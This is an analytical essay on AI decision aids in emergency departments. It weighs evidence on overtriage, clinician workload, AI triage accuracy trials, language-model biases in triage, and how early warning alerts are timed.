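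Letting either the nurse or the software raise a patient's urgency rating also increases overtriage. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients are critically ill, and nurses working alone rate 15% of the others too urgently, while the software rates 10% of them too urgently. In the table, the nurse's and the software's ratings are independent except where the nurse copies the software.

| Who decides | Missed, of 200 critical patients | Overtriaged, of 9,800 others |
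|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 40 | 1,470 |
| Nurse copies the software | 20 | 980 |
| Either may escalate | 4 | 2,303 |
| Both must agree to escalate | 56 | 147 |

Letting either the nurse or the AI escalate a patient catches 36 more critical patients than nurses alone, but it also overtriages 833 more non-critical patients, about 23 for each extra critical patient caught. It marks a quarter of all visits as urgent, up from 16%. Each overtriaged patient may be seen ahead of someone who needs care more.

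A crowded department will be tempted to let nurses dismiss the software's flags. If they dismiss every flag they disagree with, only their own judgement counts, and the department misses 40 patients, as in the top row. If the software could also block the nurses' own escalations, the result would be worse still, as the bottom row shows. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who frequently dismiss correct suggestions in favour of their first impressions.

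### The reply: compare with the clinician alone

Defenders of decision aids answer that nurses also make mistakes without software, so a fair test compares nurses who have it with nurses who do not. Unaided triage is often inaccurate. In the Northern California study by Sax and colleagues, about a third of the adults who turned out to need critical treatment had first been triaged at level 3 or below. Sax and colleagues also studied more than a million emergency visits by children, and MDedge reports that nurses triaged only 34.1% of them correctly and undertriaged 7.4%. Clinicians' judgments are not independent even when no software is involved. EMRA, the American association for doctors training in emergency medicine, warns physicians against "triage cueing bias", in which the nurse's acuity level sways their own view of the patient.

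The invented example partly supports the defenders, because nurses who copied the software blindly would still miss half as many critical patients as nurses working alone, and would overtriage fewer of the others. Some commentators go further and question whether a human check helps at all. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that AI systems alone can outperform people using the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks, although it accepts that such tests do not reflect the full breadth of clinical practice.

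This is a good argument for using accurate software, but not for relying on nurses to check it. If nurses do best by copying the software, their review adds nothing to safety, and patients depend entirely on how good the software is. That matters most for patients on whom the software performs worse than its average. Suppose it misses 30% of critical patients in a group that was rare in its training records. Nurses who judge independently would reduce that to 6%. Nurses who have learned to copy the software would miss 30%, compared with 20% if the department had never bought it.

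## Whether decision aids reduce clinicians' workload

Gong and colleagues looked for studies that measured how clinical AI affects its users' workload. They included only studies that used an established questionnaire on workload or burnout, so they excluded a large evaluation of note-writing software that had relied on its own satisfaction survey.

Of the 21 studies found, 13 tested software that writes clinical notes, and only three tested support for decisions about patient care. The others covered scan reading, draft replies to patients' messages and an app for nurses with burnout. One study took place in a working emergency department, and none involved ambulance crews or dispatchers.

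### Software that writes the notes

AI scribes have produced the most encouraging results. A scribe listens to the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a note, which the clinician edits and approves. In the strongest trial in the review, researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to use one of two scribes or to work as usual. Those with either scribe reported a lower task load. In a second randomised trial, 66 primary care clinicians reported less exhaustion and detachment when they had a scribe.

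Gong and colleagues also combined two before-and-after studies that used scales from the NASA-TLX. Ratings of effort fell by 1.29 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.42 to 2.16. Ratings of mental demand, the scale closest to cognitive offload, fell by the same amount on average, but the plausible range was from a fall of 3.64 to a rise of 1.07. This range is wide partly because the reviewers used a cautious statistical method, which makes ranges about 6.5 times wider when combining only two studies. They rate the evidence that scribes reduce workload as moderately certain overall, but the pooled result for mental demand as very uncertain.

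Both of the combined studies tested the same product, Abridge, without a control group. A health system that had invested in Abridge's maker ran one of them. Most scribe users in the review were volunteers, who may have been keener on the software than their colleagues.

An emergency physician could well benefit from a scribe too, since she would have less typing to do. We could infer little from that about triage aids or early warning systems, because an alert about a patient usually gives her something extra to deal with.

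### Three tests of decision support

The three studies of decision support had conflicting results, and Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. Overall NASA-TLX workload scores run from 0 to 100. *Assessment of Healthcare Provider Workload in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which the median for medical tasks was 50.6 and the middle half of scores lay between 39 and 61. Gong and colleagues take 10 points as the smallest difference that matters in practice.

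One of the three tools is PedsGuide, a mobile app that guides doctors through the care of babies with a fever. In 2019, Richardson, Fouquet and colleagues compared it with a standard reference tool in *Impact of Mobile Device-Based Clinical Decision Support Tool on Guideline Adherence*, using simulated cases and 32 paediatric physicians. The physicians rated mental demand at 6.34 with the app and 11.8 without it, a drop of 46%, and they followed the guidelines more closely with the app. These ratings come from one of the six NASA-TLX scales, so they are not comparable with overall scores. Gong and colleagues write in their discussion that the app did not lower mental workload, but their own table lists a reduction, and Richardson and colleagues report one.

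Another tool helps staff give a massive transfusion, the rapid replacement of blood in a patient who is bleeding heavily. *Multicenter multidisciplinary user centered design* explains that this is taxing because team members, often in different places, must carry out several tasks at once and at short notice. *Clinical decision support versus a paper-based protocol for massive transfusion* reports a randomised simulation that Sanderson, Field and colleagues ran in 2023 with 44 doctors and nurses. The average NASA-TLX score was 57.1 with the software and 64.5 with a paper protocol. The 7.4-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.005), but it is below the 10-point threshold. ANZCA's project summary, *Computerised decision support to improve efficiency and outcomes*, adds that the software made decisions more efficient, with similar efficacy.

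Only the remaining study took place in a working emergency department. Kandaswamy and colleagues (2025) examined a sepsis alert at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta with 40 clinicians and nurses. According to Gong and colleagues, the NASA-TLX score rose from 43 before the alert to 57 with it, a large increase that took it from somewhat below the median for medical tasks to somewhat above it. Staff rated their trust in the system at 3.8 out of 5, which suggests they did not dislike it.

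Despite its size, this result needs caution because it compares two periods, and a busier season or a change in staffing could account for part of the rise. Gong and colleagues also give no margin of error for it.

### Replacing a task or adding one

The simplest explanation for the conflicting results is that the tools were compared with different alternatives. In both simulations, clinicians without the software had to consult either a reference tool or a paper protocol, and the software replaced that task with an easier one. The alert in Atlanta did not replace any such document, so nurses assessed children as before and also had to respond to the alert.

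*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) indicates what responding to an alert involves. It evaluated what is probably the same alert as the workload study, which appeared in the same journal issue. When a child's score passed a threshold, a message interrupted the nurse and prompted clinicians to call a "sepsis huddle", a brief meeting about the child. Only 1,114 of the 331,061 visits after the alert was introduced (about one in 300) involved sepsis, so many of the alerts were probably false.

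The simulations had no such problem, because every simulated patient had the condition the tool was designed for. The participants also had no waiting room to think about. These differences would favour any decision aid, so a third possibility is that the benefit is smaller in real triage.

A German study offers a partial test because its tool guides a task, like the two simulated tools, but was used by doctors on real patients. Bruckelt, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system*, tested TraumaFlow at a major trauma centre in Leipzig. A doctor enters findings on a tablet while the team treats a severely injured patient. The software drafts the record and suggests next steps from national guidelines. It had reduced stress in earlier simulations.

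With real patients, TraumaFlow made no measurable difference to workload. The average workload score was 35.0 across 30 cases with TraumaFlow and 34.7 across 10 cases without it.

| Tool | What it does | Patients | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PedsGuide | Guides care of a baby with a fever | Simulated | 11.8 (mental demand only) | 6.34 (mental demand only) |
| Massive-transfusion software | Guides the response to heavy bleeding | Simulated | 64.5 | 57.1 |
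| TraumaFlow | Guides and records trauma care | Real | 34.7 | 35.0 |
| Paediatric sepsis alert | Warns staff about possible sepsis | Real | 43 | 57 |

The TraumaFlow result fits the idea that these tools look better in simulations than in real use, but it is too imprecise to establish it. With only 10 cases for comparison, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 10 points, so the study could have missed a benefit as large as the one in the transfusion simulation. More than half of the doctors also used the software only once, so they had little chance to get quicker with it.

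TraumaFlow was also not tested as a replacement for existing paperwork. Staff still completed the usual paper record after using the tablet, so it gave them an additional form to fill in. Some doctors said the detailed entries and frequent prompts increased their effort. The lead researcher, who attended cases when she could, recorded 74 prompts that called for something the team had not done or that conflicted with what it was doing. The team acted on 37% of them, including reminders to place a second intravenous line. It neither followed nor discussed another 47%, and the remaining 16% were inappropriate, such as advice to immobilise the neck of a patient with no sign of a neck injury.

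A decision aid that adds to clinicians' workload can still be worthwhile if its helpful outputs matter enough, just as a surgical checklist can be although it takes time. But the added work counts against the claim that decision aids free clinicians' attention.

### Help that clinicians ask for

The tools also differ in whether clinicians choose when to use them. A doctor opens a guideline app when she has a question, but an alert may come while a nurse is drawing up a drug for another patient. The nurse then has to stop, work out which patient the alert concerns, and later return to preparing the drug.

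Busy staff may take little from material delivered through alerts. *Lessons Learned from Sepsis Microlearning Intervention* (2025) reports a trial on hospital wards in which a short lesson on sepsis care was attached to an alert in the electronic record and introduced to groups of nurses in random order. The alert fired more than 30,000 times, but nurses opened the lesson only 30 times, and patients did not receive antibiotics sooner. The researchers think the lesson covered real gaps in knowledge but that a disruptive alert was a poor way to deliver it.

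The ratio somewhat exaggerates how much nurses neglected the lessons, because a nurse who sees the same alert every week has no reason to open the same lesson each time. Even so, 30 views in an entire trial is close to none. The trial did not measure workload. Nurses can skip an optional lesson without immediate consequences, but they still have to investigate a warning of possible sepsis because ignoring it would be unsafe.

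None of these studies separates the effect of interruption from the effect of adding a task. To do that, a hospital would have to present the same model's output in two forms, such as a pop-up message on some shifts and a column in the patient list on others, and compare the workload. The evidence so far best supports the view that software reduces workload when it takes over a task clinicians already do. Alerts may plausibly increase workload, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one small study in one hospital system.

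### Junior and senior clinicians

The same tool may also affect clinicians differently depending on their experience. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested AICare with 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians in China. AICare plots a patient's estimated risk from visit to visit and lists the measurements that most influenced the estimate. Clinicians can open each measurement to see its history. A language model then summarises the findings and makes a recommendation.

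Each clinician worked on cases with and without AICare. With it, their NASA-TLX workload ratings were lower (P = 0.023), and they were more confident in their diagnoses but no more accurate. This is a little worrying, since the added confidence may make clinicians less inclined to seek a second opinion.

Junior clinicians interacted with the display less and mostly used it to structure their analysis. Seniors opened the underlying data to look for flaws in the model's reasoning, and took slightly longer over their cases. The two groups may therefore have found the work easier or harder for different reasons. A junior doctor can save effort by letting the software organise the case. A senior who already knows how to organise it has less to gain, and may put the effort she saves into checking. Bruckelt and colleagues likewise suspect that TraumaFlow offers less relief to experienced clinicians,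 who have established routines.

Experienced staff may also have a lower workload to begin with, which leaves less for a decision aid to reduce. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* reports an average NASA-TLX workload score of 66.7 during a hospital mass-casualty exercise, with lower ratings from specialists and participants with longer experience.

It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to emergency care. The clinicians using AICare were following patients with kidney failure or assessing the risk of premature birth, work that depends on months of records. A triage nurse often has a few minutes and no patient history, and would have little time to open a chart of past measurements, let alone question it.

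### What a workload score leaves out

Time and effort do not always change together in the studies that Gong and colleagues reviewed, although supporters of decision aids often cite time savings, such as faster triage, as if they were savings in effort. In the trial of two scribes, the product with the larger fall in task load saved no significant amount of time, while the other cut documentation time by 9.5%. When radiologists in a German hospital began using software to find possible prostate cancers on scans, their reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, but their NASA-TLX scores did not change significantly. A triage tool that saves two minutes per patient could leave the nurse just as tired, particularly if the department fills those minutes with another patient.

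A lower NASA-TLX score also doesn't show whether clinicians are still checking the software's suggestions. Suppose two nurses use software that suggests an acuity level, and both rate their workload at 40, down from 50. One compares every suggestion with the patient's vital signs and saves effort because the software has already gathered them. The other has stopped looking at the vital signs and would miss a wrong suggestion that the first nurse would notice.

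This ambiguity affects even the good results for scribes. Neither of the two randomised scribe trials measured the accuracy of the finished notes, so part of the relief could come from physicians approving drafts they had not read closely. Gong and colleagues suggest that verification burden may explain the higher workload scores with the sepsis alert, but interruptions, extra meetings or additional treatment could have produced the same increase. None of the studies measured verification burden directly, so the critics' claim that checking cancels out the savings remains untested.

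A questionnaire also measures workload only for the people who fill it in. The hospital that adopted Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning system for detecting sepsis, created a new post of Sepsis Watch nurse, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. This nurse may well save colleagues some work, but a survey of those colleagues alone would overstate the saving, because some of the work has moved to the new nurse. The hospital could also have spent that nurse's salary on another bedside nurse.

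The workload scores are also open to doubt. Clinicians know whether they are using the new software, and those who like it may rate the same work as easier. Said, Gozdzik and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, note that few studies had examined whether the NASA-TLX is valid in health care. Doctors in the Leipzig trauma room, for instance, gave an oddly low average score of about 35, below three-quarters of the scores for medical tasks in the meta-analysis. They may have been rating only their own part in a large team, or may have become used to the pressure. In either case, a low starting score leaves little room for a tool to show an improvement.

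Researchers are trying to measure cognitive load without relying on questionnaires completed afterwards. In *Feasibility of Real-Time Cognitive Load Assessment Using Electronic Health Record Data*, two emergency physicians wore heart rate and skin conductance sensors over a total of 18 shifts, while researchers logged their activity in the electronic record every 15 minutes. The physicians' ratings of effort correlated more strongly with some measures of activity in the record (0.30 to 0.38) than with how ill their patients were (0.05 to 0.10). Two people are far too few to establish that using the record is more tiring than caring for very sick patients. With more participants, though, the method could show how a clinician's load changes in the minutes after an alert, which a single rating at the end of a case or shift cannot show.

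## Whether AI finds the sickest patients at arrival

Extra work for clinicians may be worthwhile if the software recognises critically ill patients whom nurses rate too low. Nurses in Northern California gave a rating of level 3 or below to about a third of the patients who later needed critical treatment. Software that copied those ratings perfectly would miss the same patients. The most useful studies therefore compare triage decisions with what later happened to the patients, preferably where nurses used the software in their ordinary work.

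### From complaint and vital signs to a suggested level

TriageGO is a triage aid developed at Johns Hopkins University. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how it works. It takes in the patient's age and sex, how she arrived, her main complaint, her existing medical problems and five vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and systolic blood pressure). From these it estimates three probabilities:

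- that she will need critical care, meaning that she goes to intensive care or dies in hospital
- that she will need emergency surgery, meaning an operation within 12 hours of the decision to admit her or send her elsewhere
- that the hospital will admit her

TriageGO suggests level 1 or 2 if the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold. Otherwise it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. This can give a different level from the resource count on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). A patient who needs a blood test and an X-ray is level 3 on the ESI, but TriageGO may suggest level 4 if she is very likely to go home afterwards.

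The suggestion appears within seconds, with reasons in plain language. TriageGO derives these reasons from Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a result among its contributing factors. The method adds the patient's details to the model one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each detail changes the estimate. Suppose the average patient has a 2% risk of needing critical care and the woman with the cough has a 6% risk. The method might attribute 2 percentage points of the difference to her breathing rate, 1.5 to her age, 1 to her pulse and −0.5 to her oxygen saturation, for a total of 4. The nurse can then see which details most affected the estimate, but not whether it is right, because a wrong estimate can be broken down in the same way.

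The nurse can still choose a different level. She may know things the model doesn't use, such as how the woman looks or what her daughter said about the past two days.

### Three emergency departments, before and after

Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025) evaluated TriageGO in *Impact of artificial intelligence–based triage decision support on emergency department care*. They compared visits to three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven system during the 180 days before and the 180 days after each department introduced TriageGO. The study covered 174,648 visits, 83,404 before and 91,244 after.

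After the change, nurses identified 83.1% of the patients who went on to need critical care, up from 78.8%. At these rates, they would miss 169 of every 1,000 such patients instead of 212, about a fifth fewer.

The most encouraging finding in the study is that nurses recognised more of the critically ill while giving a smaller share of all patients a high priority. Based on Levin and colleagues' counts, the share of visits at level 1 or 2 fell slightly, from 27.3% to 24.9%. Level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%, and levels 4 and 5 together grew from 23.9% to 35.4%. The software therefore did not produce this gain simply by pushing nurses to rate more patients as urgent.

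The median time from arrival to reaching a care area also fell, from 12 minutes to 8, but this is weaker evidence about the sickest patients. Many emergency departments send people at levels 4 and 5 to a separate fast-track area, and far more patients had those levels after the change, so they may account for much of the time saved.

A before-and-after study can't separate the software's effect from that of anything else that changed at about the same time. The departments started using TriageGO between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was still affecting who came to hospital and how many nurses were at work. The mix of illnesses also changes with the seasons, and some are easier to recognise as critical than others. A department that started in May 2021 would have compared a pandemic winter with the following summer and autumn, and one that started in April 2023 would also have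 had winter in its "before" period. Nurses may also have triaged more carefully because they were learning a new system and knew that somebody was studying the results.

The staggered start helps somewhat, since a single local event is unlikely to have coincided with the software's introduction in all three departments. The median length of stay fell by 6.1%, and after adjusting for measured differences, Levin and colleagues attributed a 5% reduction to the software. They acknowledge that unmeasured differences may account for part of the change. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, a summary for doctors, rates the evidence as good. That seems fair for the finding that triage improved, but generous for the conclusion that the software caused all of the improvement.

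The researchers also have commercial ties to the product. Johns Hopkins has licensed TriageGO to Radiometer, a Danaher subsidiary. The university, Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson are entitled to royalties, and both men work for another Danaher subsidiary. Hinson co-wrote the Yale study. Andrew Taylor, who led it, reports research funding from Beckman Coulter, which Danaher also owns. The figures may still be right, but an evaluation by people without these ties would be valuable.

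A hospital could profit from the software even if it found no additional critically ill patients, because the financial benefit comes from moving patients through faster. Danaher funded the analysis by Levin and colleagues, who estimate that the three departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million, mainly because they handled 9.6% more visits without adding staff or space. By that accounting, a crowded department that became 5% more efficient could pay up to $66 a visit for the software and still break even. If costs rise with every extra visit, as public analyses usually assume, the break-even price is $4.69.

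### An implausible fall in deaths in Istanbul

Random assignment would avoid most of the problems of a before-and-after comparison. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, reports very strong results from a very large study that used it. A computer selected 18,000 adults from about 69,000 visits to a state hospital in Istanbul over 23 days in autumn 2024, and assigned 6,000 to each of three triage methods. Nurses used the ESI for one group, the Manchester Triage System (a European scale with a flowchart for each complaint) for another, and a commercial program called Infermedica for the third. With Infermedica, the nurse enters the patient's age, sex and one to three symptoms, plus medical history and vital signs if available. The program asks follow-up questions, then gives a risk score and suggests a category.

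| | Infermedica | ESI | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a doctor | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Complications | 4.4% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Patients classed as in poor condition | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Average satisfaction, out of 10 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

The most striking result is that the odds of dying in the emergency department were 0.39 times as high with Infermedica as with the Manchester system (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio 0.32 to 0.47). The odds are the number of patients who die divided by the number who survive.

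That interval indicates roughly how many people must have died. The more deaths there are, the narrower the interval, because the standard error of the logarithm of an odds ratio is approximately

√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

where a and b are the deaths in the two groups and c and d are the survivors. The reported interval implies a standard error of (ln 0.47 − ln 0.32) / 3.92, or about 0.098. With 6,000 patients in each group, this fits about 150 deaths with Infermedica and 370 with the Manchester system, or 2.5% and 6.2%. The calculation is rough because Boğa adjusted the odds ratio for other factors, but the true numbers can't be very different.

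These death rates are hard to believe, because the study excluded everyone with unstable vital signs or an immediate need for lifesaving treatment. In a Dutch trial of emergency patients with a median age of 69, most of whom were admitted, 6.9% died within 31 days. If the reported rates are right, almost as large a share of the Manchester group in Istanbul died during the emergency visit alone.

The size of the benefit is equally hard to believe. Triage affects patients mainly by changing how soon they are seen and where they are sent. If triage caused the whole difference, then seeing a doctor about 20 minutes sooner, plus any better placement, saved about 220 of 6,000 apparently stable patients, or one in 27.

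Sicker patients may explain some of the extra deaths in the Manchester group. The table shows twice as many patients in poor condition there as in either of the other groups, by a definition that Boğa says was the same for all three and based on vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses at arrival. Random assignment of 6,000 people to each group would have made these shares nearly equal, so either the Manchester patients were sicker from the start or the triage method influenced how staff classed them. Sicker patients would not explain the gap between Infermedica and the ESI (odds ratio 0.61), because patients in those two groups were in similar condition.

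The study has other problems:

- Boğa calls it randomised but also observational. An ethics committee approved it in June 2025, seven months after the data collection ended, as an analysis of routine data without any intervention. But the hospital normally uses a three-colour triage system, and the nurses had 24 hours of training in the three methods under study.
- The analysis adjusted for triage category, which the methods under comparison had themselves assigned.
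- Two doctors reviewed 300 charts in each group for errors, but the paper reports errors as counts out of 6,000.
- All the satisfaction scores were between 8 and 10 for Infermedica, between 7 and 9 for the ESI and between 6 and 8 for the Manchester system. Thousands of real patients would almost certainly have given more varied answers.

Boğa warns repeatedly against drawing causal conclusions. The warning is justified, and the mortality result shouldn't count as evidence that AI triage saves lives.

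### A better forecast that changed one treatment plan

The Dutch trial, MARS-ED, had a sounder design but a much less impressive result. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), researchers at Maastricht University Medical Center randomly assigned 1,303 adults under the care of internal medicine specialists in the emergency department to two groups. For 644 patients, the doctor could see RISKINDEX, a machine-learning score that predicts death within 31 days from age, sex and routine blood tests. The other 659 received usual care without the score.

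According to the trial's protocol, *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*, RISKINDEX needs blood results from the first two hours of the visit, so it isn't a tool for the triage desk. The trial is still relevant to triage because it tested whether better predictions of which patients are in danger change what emergency clinicians do.

RISKINDEX gave better forecasts, with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for three questions about the doctors' impressions and 0.65 to 0.75 for NEWS and two scores used for very ill patients. It had done better in earlier tests at three other hospitals, where its AUROC was 0.88 to 0.98 according to the protocol.

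Doctors changed the treatment plan for only one of the 644 patients. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups, and 45 patients died in each. The trial was too small to detect a modest effect on deaths, but one changed plan in 644 makes a true rate above 1% unlikely.

The timing of the score may explain much of this. Doctors saw it only after they had fully assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan. By then a doctor has a diagnosis in mind and may have told the patient what will happen next. She needs a reason to think she has missed something before she changes the plan, and she can't tell from a single number what that might be.

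The doctors changed almost none of their plans in response to the score, although it often differed from what they expected. It was higher than expected for 26.6% of patients, or about 170 people, and lower for 24.6%, so agreement with their own judgment can't be the only reason they ignored it. A group of doctors rated the score's added value as low.

Other explanations are possible. A high risk of dying within a month doesn't indicate a particular treatment, and a very old patient with advanced cancer may have a high score and already be receiving the right care. The doctors also admitted 62.5% of the patients in the trial, so many high-risk patients were going to a ward anyway. The trial can't separate these explanations from the effect of timing, because every doctor who saw the score saw it at the same stage. A trial that showed the score to some doctors before they made a plan and to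 others afterwards could separate them. Showing it earlier might well change more plans, including some that were right.

TriageGO's better result is compatible with this one. The triage nurse has to choose a level for every patient, and TriageGO suggests one at that moment, so the nurse can act on it without rethinking a diagnosis or finding a new treatment. However, the evidence for TriageGO comes from a weaker study design, and nobody has yet tested it in a randomised trial of this kind.

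### What the pooled accuracy figures imply

Most research on AI triage has measured how well models rank patients, without testing whether anyone acts on the ranking. Ashour and El-Banna found 27 studies for their October 2026 review but could combine only four, which gave a pooled AUROC of 0.874. The results of those four differed far more than chance would explain. They calculate that a similar study in a new setting could find an AUROC anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.92.

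In four studies that compared an AI model with a conventional method in the same patients, the model's AUROC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher. Ashour and El-Banna modelled what such a gap might mean for 10,000 emergency visits, and projected 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false escalations, meaning patients who are moved up the queue but turn out not to be critically ill.

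On these figures, each additional critical case found would bring between about one and ten false escalations, depending on which ends of the two ranges are combined. That is well below the roughly 23 per extra case in the invented example where either the nurse or the software could raise a patient's urgency. But the projection depends on assumptions about how common critical illness is and which cut-off a hospital chooses, and no hospital has observed these numbers.

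The Yale study allows a rough check of the projection. If 2% of patients are critically ill, 10,000 visits include 200 of them, and an improvement of 4.3 percentage points means about nine fewer missed cases. That is slightly below the projected range. One possible reason is that nurses don't accept every suggestion, so a model improves triage less in practice than on paper.

The reviewers also criticise the underlying studies for reporting too little about calibration and for seldom testing models on data from other hospitals. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 5% of patients given a 5% risk become critically ill. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because a model that doubled every patient's risk would still rank them in the same order. But a tool like TriageGO compares each risk with a fixed threshold, so doubled risks would send far too many patients to level 2. This is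 a good reason to fit the model separately to each hospital, as TriageGO's developers do.

A model's accuracy also depends on what it predicts. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York compared a model's forecasts of hospital admission with those of more than 500 triage nurses, over nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals. The model forecast admission well, and adding the nurses' predictions did not make it significantly more accurate, according to *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. That result may not hold for urgency, which is different from admission. Someone with a broken hip will almost certainly be admitted but can often wait a while, whereas someone with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment at once and may go home the same day.

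### Language models and the difference between diagnosis and urgency

Early studies of large language models in triage measured accuracy against nurses' decisions. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had a model read the notes from 251,000 adult emergency visits and judge how urgently patients needed treatment. They then compared its judgements with the nurses' ESI levels. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024), the university's account of the study, reports that the model did as well as a physician. Because nurses often assign the wrong level, this result can't show that a model would catch the patients they miss.

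*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) used a better standard, the patient's actual diagnosis. One experiment drew on the unedited records of 76 patients at the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced internal medicine physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in the visit, using only what the record contained by then. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. When asked whether a list came from the AI or a physician, one answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

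| Lists containing the right diagnosis or one very close to it | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| At the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| At admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the physicians was largest at triage, when the record contains the least information. At that stage, the model was right about 51 of the 76 patients, while the two physicians were right about 42 and 38. The sample is small, and the two scorers gave the same mark to only 54% of the lists, but the advantage at triage was statistically significant. Current models would probably do better, since o1 dates from 2024 and OpenAI has replaced it several times.

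This is strong evidence that a language model can suggest diagnoses from a record with little information. It is only indirect evidence about triage, as Brodeur and colleagues point out, because emergency decisions are often about whom to treat first, where to send patients and what to do immediately. The study also compared the model with internal medicine physicians reading a record, whereas a triage nurse or emergency physician sees and hears the patient.

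Another experiment in the paper is more relevant to identifying patients in danger. Using written teaching cases, the researchers counted how many of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared in each list at the triage stage. Lists from o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, typically included 92% of them, which was not significantly better than lists from physicians or the older GPT-4. With only 18 cases, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

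An average can also hide important failures. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects that the paper does not analyse which patients the model got wrong. Its errors might be more common among older people, those who don't speak English or those with unusual symptoms.

A sensible diagnosis can even lead a model to underestimate how sick a patient is. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same invented patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision, other visual disturbances and morning nausea, changing only the stated age and sex. For younger women, the models recommended the emergency department in at most 6.7% of trials. For men of the same age, Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended it in 23.3% of trials, GPT-5.4-mini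 in 66.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7%. The difference disappeared at age 65.

The models tended to attribute the younger women's symptoms to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that mostly affects women of childbearing age. For men, they still listed a brain tumour or other growth as a possible cause. The diagnosis for the women is a reasonable first guess, but they could also have a growth, and the models rated the symptoms about equally severe in both sexes. Triage has to account for a dangerous cause even when another is more likely. Wong tested only one set of symptoms, 30 times for each combination of model, age and sex, so the study shows that this error can occur but not how common it is.

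### One detail in the record

Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas looked for similar errors in real records and published the results in October 2026, in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*. According to Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, the team took records from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess and paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, although only one of each pair later deteriorated. They asked several language models which patient should go first. Given only neutral clinical facts, the models chose the patient who later deteriorated well over half the time.

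The researchers then added a single detail to that patient's summary and asked again. They tried 18 kinds of detail over 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient as a frequent emergency department user lowered their priority in every model and both sets of records, and reversed the model's correct choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies reversed the correct choice in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

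A frequent visitor may, on average, be less likely to have an emergency this time. If so, the detail is informative, and the models' use of it might help with some patients even though it harms others. The experiment couldn't reveal any such benefit because the researchers added the detail only to the cases of patients who later deteriorated, so any change it caused in a model's answer was bound to be a mistake.

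That defence doesn't explain the effect of wording. The researchers also worded the same idea both neutrally, for instance by describing someone as an established patient with several chronic conditions, and with a stigmatising phrase. The stigmatising version always did more harm, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The effects varied considerably in size between models, and Philip Jarrett, who led the study, advises hospitals to test each tool against real patients' outcomes before using it.

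The study compared pairs of patients in an experiment, and no nurse saw the models' answers. A nurse reviewing them might not have corrected the errors. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) notes that human assessments are subject to the same stigmas. A nurse who has read "frequent visitor" in the chart may not question the software when it ranks that patient second.

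## Whether alerts arrive before clinicians already suspect trouble

An early warning system may identify the right patients but alert clinicians too late to help them, so a fair test has to measure when alerts came as well as whether they were right. Most of the evidence concerns sepsis. Developers and researchers often report lead times of several hours, but the figure depends heavily on which event they count back from.

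### Lead time depends on the clock

Suppose a man recovering from bowel surgery on a ward becomes feverish and drowsy in the morning. His doctor orders blood cultures to look for bacteria and a lactate test, which can show that his tissues are short of oxygen. The software raises its alert at 11:00.

| Time | Event | Timing of the 11:00 alert |
|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | The doctor orders cultures and a lactate test | 40 minutes late |
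| 10:45 | The doctor orders antibiotics | 15 minutes late |
| 12:30 | The man's record meets a formal definition of sepsis | 1.5 hours early |
| 14:00 | An older warning score reaches its alarm level | 3 hours early |

The developer could truthfully report a lead time of three hours even if the alert came after the doctor had started treatment.

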